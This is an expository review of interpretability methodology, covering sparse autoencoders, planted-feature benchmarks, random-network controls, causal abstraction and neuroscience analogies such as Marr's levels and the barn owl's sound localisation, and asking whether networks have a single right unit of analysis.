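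Another objection is that three games, recorded only as they start up, cover too narrow a range of behaviour. Jonas and Kording accept this. They say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and that knowing about adders in advance would have let them search for one. So some of the failure comes from the experiments rather than the analyses. But they point out that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since hardly any task makes an animal use only one kind of computation.

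### Using artificial networks instead

Grace Lindsay proposed in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that trained networks would make better test subjects than a chip. Artificial neurons, like brain cells, combine many inputs and work in parallel, and networks trained to recognise objects can partly predict the activity of cells in the primate visual cortex. For a test to be valid, the network must meet the method's assumptions, but it doesn't have to work as a brain does. Some analyses are hard to test because most networks lack what they measure, for example field potentials or random variation that cells share.

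Lindsay sees an advantage in not knowing the answer beforehand. An analyst who knows it may steer the analysis towards it, and systems built by hand tend to contain only the simple mechanisms that people already expect. She would instead judge a method by whether its results survive further experiments, using four grades:

1. The method gives no interpretable result.
2. The result suggests an idea, but nothing precise enough to test.
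3. The result leads to a clear experiment.
4. The experiment confirms the result.

For example, she imagines a network that classifies handwritten digits in pictures with different kinds of visual noise. A method separates the network's activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If removing the noise components improves the network's accuracy, the method earns the top grade. She also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and report every outcome, including failures.

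Some earlier experiments fit this plan. Lindsay cites several in which the selectivity of single neurons mattered much less for a network's performance than neuroscientists would expect, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute several properties of their inputs equally well. The properties that were easier to compute accounted for more of the variance in the activations, so an analysis of the highest-variance directions would overstate their importance.

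### Transformers compiled from programs

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which steps the network carries out. For example, a program might report, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "axbx", it first marks the letters 0, 1, 0, 1, and then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. In the compiled transformer, an attention head does the averaging. A method that attributes the averaging to an MLP block is wrong, even if its account predicts every output.

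In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the program from the compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its programs gave the same outputs as the originals. Some of the inexact programs may differ only trivially, for example in the order of two independent steps. But the model learned from many compiled examples, so it may depend on regularities that only the Tracr compiler produces.

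Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, and nobody expects to compile a full language model. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, a more realistic benchmark, by training transformers to follow chosen circuits. The training makes specific parts of the model perform the steps of the circuit and stops the other parts from affecting the output. Researchers can then compare the circuit a method finds with the known circuit, part by part, instead of relying on a faithfulness score.

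### Planted features

Researchers can test SAEs without a network by generating artificial activation vectors from features they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each vector. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use about 20 at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

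When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these was BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input. It recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as is probably the case in language models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. This fits the theory of Peng and colleagues, which guarantees only the recovery of common features.

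An SAE can reconstruct vectors well without finding the features, because other directions may allow an equally good reconstruction. Suppose two features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and both are present in every input, with varying strengths. Latents along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can rebuild every input exactly using at most two latents at a time, as few as the true features need. But no latent has a similarity above 0.71 with either feature.

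Feature recovery seems to depend heavily on how many features are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes from theory and synthetic data that SAEs generally can't recover every feature unless the features are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a different training algorithm recovered nearly all of 4,096 planted features in 128 dimensions, but each vector contained only three features.

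In these experiments the features were random and mostly unrelated. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) made the data more like language, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together, and many belonged to hierarchies in which one feature could be active only if another was, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". None of the five types of SAE tested recovered the features perfectly. The Matryoshka SAE, which must also reconstruct each vector using only the first part of its dictionary, matched the features best, but its reconstructions were relatively poor. Another type, which chooses its latents one after another, reconstructed the vectors well by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the features.

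Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on such data is unlikely to work on a real model, because the data consist of exactly the kind of features that SAEs are designed to find. This argument is reasonable, but real activations could be easier in some respects, since nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much their directions overlap.

Success would prove less, because an SAE that recovered all the planted features would show that it can find sparse directions that combine by addition where they exist, but would give no evidence that a language model contains them. If a model combines words and roles by multiplication, as McCoy and colleagues propose, the same SAE would still produce a dictionary for it, and its success on planted features would be no reason to treat the latents as the model's own units.

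### Checking the scores

Researchers usually have to judge SAEs for real models by indirect scores, such as how well a language model can describe the latents. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores distinguish trained SAEs from ones with parts fixed at random values. In Gemma 2 2B, fixing the decoder's directions at random lowered the explained variance of one type of SAE from 0.85 to 0.58. In another type, the score for changing one fact about a city without disturbing others fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. But when they used the single best latent to detect a concept such as a profession, the random directions did as well as the trained ones, with an accuracy of 0.70. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by chance.

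In their most striking comparison, Korznikov and colleagues let the SAEs' directions move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on descriptions (0.88 against 0.90) and equalled or beat them at editing facts. The constraint leaves considerable room for learning, although the researchers treat this as a random baseline. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. The SAEs with completely fixed directions are a cleaner test, and they differed from trained ones on most scores, though often by less than one might expect.

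*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found worse faults in two popular scores. Both remove the latents that seem most relevant to a concept and measure the effect on a classifier. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On planted features, one of the two tended to rank worse SAEs higher when it removed many latents. The most reliable score used classifiers for 113 datasets, but it also had trouble telling similar SAEs apart.

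### Autoencoders for untrained transformers

A further control is to leave the SAE alone and randomise the network it describes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
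- the model before any training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained vectors for individual tokens left in place
- a control in which the weights were trained, but each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, so that the input carried no information about the text

For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the latent. It was then given new texts with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in most layers, while the control stayed close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored relatively lower.

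Random weights can preserve enough of the text to produce this result. If an activation vector is the sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

W(z₁a₁ + z₂a₂) = z₁(Wa₁) + z₂(Wa₂)

The directions change, but the vector still contains the same two features at the same strengths, so an SAE can find them. The nonlinear functions complicate this. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks may preserve sparse structure or even add to it, but did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

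The latents look less impressive than their scores. In layer 20 of one randomised model, a latent responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions", but it was automatically described as a latent for people or things with authority. To see how common such latents were, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model, while most latents in the randomised models kept responding to one or a few tokens.

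The experiment shows that a high average description score alone isn't evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. It doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion. They add that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly, since passing on each token's identity is a simple computation.

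Other experiments have found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues' description scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which agrees with the larger gap in the smallest Pythia model. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because each word is rare and already has a meaning, so a latent that detects one word is easy to describe. A useful pattern in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any single input. Only the trained version of the largest Pythia model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

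## Whether there is one right unit

Planted features and compiled programs have a correct decomposition because somebody put it there. Researchers disagree about whether a trained network or a brain has one. Some think it does and that better methods will find it. Others think the right unit depends on what an investigator wants to know or do. A third group, more common in neuroscience, thinks investigators should start with the behaviour and look for internal parts only once they know what the behaviour requires.

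Bricken's group conjectured that networks have true features, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg have developed this view furthest. Some latents recur across dictionary sizes and training texts, which would be surprising if latents were only a convenient way to divide up the activations, although a shared training objective may explain part of the recurrence. The failures of neurons and SAE latents are evidence only against those two candidates. Mueller and colleagues think that better units almost certainly remain undiscovered, but finding a better unit would not show that it is the only good one.

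### Starting from behaviour

In his 1982 book *Vision*, David Marr described three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level the steps it takes, and the implementation level the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr thought the steps were much easier to work out from the problem than from the parts. He compared studying perception through nerve cells alone to studying flight through feathers alone.

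Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues renewed this argument in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017). They accept that experimenters must intervene on cells to establish causes, but deny that being able to switch a behaviour on or off amounts to understanding it. One of their examples is how a barn owl locates a sound in the dark. A sound from the right reaches the right ear perhaps 100 microseconds before the left. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along fibres with different delays to a row of cells, each of which fires only when both signals arrive together. A cell whose right-ear fibre takes 100 microseconds longer than its left-ear fibre fires for this sound, so the position of the active cell indicates the sound's direction.

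Experiments on owls later confirmed much of the model. Gerbils solve the same problem differently, probably by comparing the activity of two large groups of cells.

| Level | Barn owl | Gerbil |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Find a sound's horizontal direction from the difference in arrival time | The same |
| Algorithm | Find the delay at which the two signals coincide | Compare the activity of two broadly tuned groups |
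| Implementation | Fibres with graded delays and cells that detect coincidence | Cells whose timing depends on precise inhibition |

Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have understood the owl's circuit from recordings and anatomy without Jeffress's hypothesis. They make a similar point about mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. Some researchers concluded that these cells understand the other's intention, but Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments included no separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything. They also doubt that Yuste's move from single cells to networks helps much without a theory connecting the network to behaviour.

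Behavioural experiments can reveal parts of a process that a circuit diagram would not. When people learn to correct for a disturbance to their reaching movements, their improvement seems to come from a single error-correcting process. Experimenters varied the instructions and feedback and found that the improvement comes from a combination of error correction, learning from reward and deliberate strategy.

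The owl and the gerbil also show the limits of this approach. They perform the same task, but one cell's place in a row is informative in the owl, while in the gerbil the informative quantity is probably a difference between two groups of cells. An analysis of the task can't determine which unit an animal uses, and it can suggest steps that the system doesn't take. Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by first adding 6 and 8, although an analysis of the task might suggest a calculation on a circle of twelve. Krakauer and colleagues can reply that they recommend behavioural work first "for the most part", and that findings about the parts should then change the account of the algorithm. This works only if experimenters test the expected algorithm against alternatives instead of just looking for signs of it.

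### Choosing a unit for a purpose

Mueller and colleagues treat every candidate unit as a causal mediator, meaning something that lies on a path from the input to the output and carries part of the input's effect. They measure its importance by its indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m measures the behaviour on input x, z₁ is the mediator's normal value, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the mediator to z₂. If a model's score for "Mary" normally exceeds its score for "John" by 3, but by only 0.5 after an experimenter replaces one head's output, the head's indirect effect is 2.5. The same formula applies to a layer, a neuron or a direction, so researchers can use it to compare these units without assuming in advance that one is better.

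| Mediator | Granularity | Cost of the search | Labels or hypothesis | Causal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Coarse | Low, because there are few | No hypothesis | Frequent side effects |
| Attention head | Medium | Low | No hypothesis | Other heads may compensate |
| Neuron | Fine | One run each, or a fast approximation | No hypothesis | Direct, but may affect several features |
| Set of neurons | Adjustable | 2ⁿ possible sets of n neurons | No hypothesis | Includes joint effects |
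| Supervised subspace | Adjustable | Training for each hypothesis | Both, in most methods | The search can use interventions directly |
| SAE latent | Fine | Training a large dictionary | Neither, but each latent needs a description | Needs a separate test |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the best mediator depends on the goal. SAE latents are a reasonable start for someone with no idea how a model produces a behaviour. Someone with a definite hypothesis can search for a subspace that fits it, and someone who only wants to know where something happens may need only whole layers or heads. A unit that suits one purpose may still not suit a closely related one. They cite Peter Hase and colleagues, who found that the places where causal tests locate a fact are not the best places to edit it.

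Joshi and colleagues make the dependence on purpose more precise by asking how much units can be mixed before each task fails. In the layer with h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, a linear classifier can detect French equally well from h₁ and h₂ or from a and b, because its weights can undo the mixing. Removing French without affecting dogs requires the direction for a. Steering (changing a model's activations to shift its behaviour) may require only a subspace that holds several related concepts, without separating them.

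### Known concepts and simple supervised methods

If units are tools, they should at least outperform simpler tools. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released AxBench, which tests methods for detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. One of the simplest methods computes the average activations for texts that contain a concept and for texts that don't, and uses the difference as a direction.

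This direction averaged 0.94 on detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SAE latents scored about 0.70 when picked by their published descriptions and about 0.92 when picked with labelled examples, so much of the gap came from wrong or imprecise descriptions. On steering, which was scored from 0 to 2, SAE latents scored 0.17 and the difference of averages scored 0.24. Asking for the concept in the prompt, which uses no internal unit, scored 0.89.

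Later that year, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. A latent that is active when a concept appears in the input can be a good unit for detecting that concept but a poor one for steering, because it may do little to make the model write about it. When they kept only latents with a clear effect on the output, steering improved by a factor of two to three and became competitive with supervised methods.

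The results for detection were less encouraging. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared classifiers that used SAE latents with ordinary ones on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples, wrong labels or a change in the kind of text. SAE latents sometimes did better, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that an ordinary linear classifier recognised new kinds of harmful requests better than one that used a few SAE latents, and the team gave research on SAEs lower priority.

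In all these tests, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, which supervised methods require but SAEs don't. The comparisons therefore leave out discovering unknown concepts, the task where SAEs have the clearest advantage. Kenny Peng and colleagues made this point in 2025, recommending SAEs for that task but not for acting on known concepts.

Some researchers would judge all units by such tests. Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that interpretability should aim at measurable tasks that would help with a larger goal if solved. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on that task but fail on the real one. They see an example in SAE classifiers that failed on new kinds of text, because the training texts did not determine which latents would keep working.

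### Several explanations of one small network

Realists need some way to recognise the right units. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They used networks small enough to check all or most of the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

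They first enumerated the network's circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. This produced 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

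An invented network shows how this can happen. It takes inputs a and b, has neurons p = ReLU(a − b), q = ReLU(b − a), r = a + b and s = ReLU(a + b − 1), and outputs (p + q + r − 2s)/2.

| a, b | p, q | r, s | (p + q)/2 | (r − 2s)/2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

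If any output above ¼ counts as 1, p and q alone compute XOR, and so do r and s. The first pair checks for "a without b" or "b without a", and the second checks for "at least one, but not both". A realist can accept both circuits, because the network contains both mechanisms and a complete account would include them.

The meaning of r, which can be 0, 1 or 2, is harder to settle. It is an OR gate if an investigator treats both 1 and 2 as true, and an AND gate if only 2 counts as true. Both readings are consistent with the full network's output, because p and q already distinguish the cases that matter. Describing r as a count would avoid the choice, but the search allowed only gates with two values. Some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found may therefore come from that restriction.

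Larger networks had more explanations. When each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so networks with less spare capacity may be less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

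They found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. They suggest also requiring a reason for whatever an explanation leaves out, which would rule out p and q as the full explanation of the invented network. But they also question whether there needs to be only one explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

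### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers often support claims about units with causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Suppose a network sees two pairs of letters and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. For A, A, B, C, the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. For A, B, C, C, the first pair doesn't match. If an experimenter copies the network's result for the first pair from the second input into the first, the answer should change to yes, because the network now treats both pairs as not matching. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

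To make a swap, the experimenter needs to know which part of the activation vector holds the result of the comparison. An alignment map, which is an invertible function, rewrites the vector in new coordinates and assigns some of them to that result. Experimenters usually allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under a few assumptions, that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input and be able to lead to any output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

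An unrestricted map can work roughly like a codebook. Each activation vector identifies its input, so the map can assign coordinates to the vectors such that each swap produces a vector that leads to the required answer. The algorithm is then more in the map than in the network. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

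In their experiments, though, flexible maps also scored well on test inputs they had not been trained on. In a small network trained on the comparison task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network held the comparisons. With non-linear maps the difference disappeared, and these maps reached over 80 per cent even when the network had random weights. For sentences like "Mary and John", they reached 100 per cent on untrained Pythia models, which could not do the task at all. But the match to an algorithm that copies the first item before comparing anything stayed near 50 per cent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was still not flexible enough.

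Limiting the map makes the test informative again, but the limit needs a reason. Using a map that can't mix neurons means assuming that each step has its own neurons, and using a linear map means assuming that the network stores the results in linear subspaces. One reason to accept the linear limit is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums, so a linear map does little that the network couldn't do itself. Another comes from the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, which has 410 million parameters. Linear maps scored well on it only as it learned the task, while an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. But a linear map would miss anything the network stores in a non-linear way, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

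Experimenters can run the same map on an untrained network, as Heap and colleagues did with SAEs, and test it on inputs of a different kind. These controls can reveal when a map's success comes from the map itself rather than from the network, but they can't show that the units identified by the remaining maps are the only correct ones. The results of Méloux and Sutter don't refute realism, since a network could have basic parts that these criteria fail to single out. A realist has to say what else would single them out. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theorem is an attempt to do this, but it assumes that features add together and are sparse, which researchers have to establish separately for each network.

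### Units defined by what they do

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units. If a single cell seems to explain a behaviour, an experimenter can check whether the rest of the population is enough to produce it without that cell, and if a population pattern seems to explain it, whether a few cells are enough. In some language models, the algorithm a circuit carries out stays much the same during training while the heads that carry it out change, so a description of the algorithm stays accurate for longer than a list of the heads.

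The mouse motor cortex provides an example of a unit that depends on how its parts are connected. Before a mouse makes a delayed movement, the activity of cells in an area on both sides of the motor cortex predicts the movement. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the movement was due. Each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Saying that the mouse holds its plan in one side, or in any fixed group of cells, would miss this.

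A global workspace is a still coarser candidate. Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the brain has a system of limited capacity that makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. His proposal defines the unit by its function, without specifying which cells belong to it. In a language model, wide availability alone would be too weak a test, because every later layer can read the residual stream. A workspace would also have to hold only a small part of the information in the stream, and changing its contents would have to affect many different tasks. For example, replacing "France" with "Spain" in the proposed workspace should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and neighbours. Even if a model passed this test, its workspace could consist of neurons, directions or something else, so finding one would not settle the choice between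 smaller units.

### Matching claims about units to evidence

Both Joshi's and Hu's groups try to state how much each kind of result can support, whatever the unit.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier can read a property from a unit | The information is there | The system uses it |
| An SAE has low error and its latents have accurate descriptions | A sparse description fits the data | The latents are the only correct units |
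| Changing a unit changes the behaviour | The unit affects the behaviour on the inputs tested | It is the only unit that does, or it performs a particular step |
| Adding a direction steers the model | The direction offers some control | The model itself uses that direction for the concept |
| A change has the specific effects that a proposed role predicts | The unit plays that role | The unit's place in the whole mechanism |

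A unit can affect a behaviour without playing a particular role in it. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupted the birds' song, but the birds recovered their song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change had disturbed other circuits that depend on the region, so the immediate effect did not show that the region produces the song. To identify a unit's role, Hu and colleagues want experimenters to predict when and where a change will have effects, and which quantities should stay the same.

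Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims, from 50 papers on the internal workings of models, with the methods behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, for instance by calling a group of components "the" circuit after an experiment that had shown only that changing those components affects the output. The count depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, and Joshi and colleagues don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.
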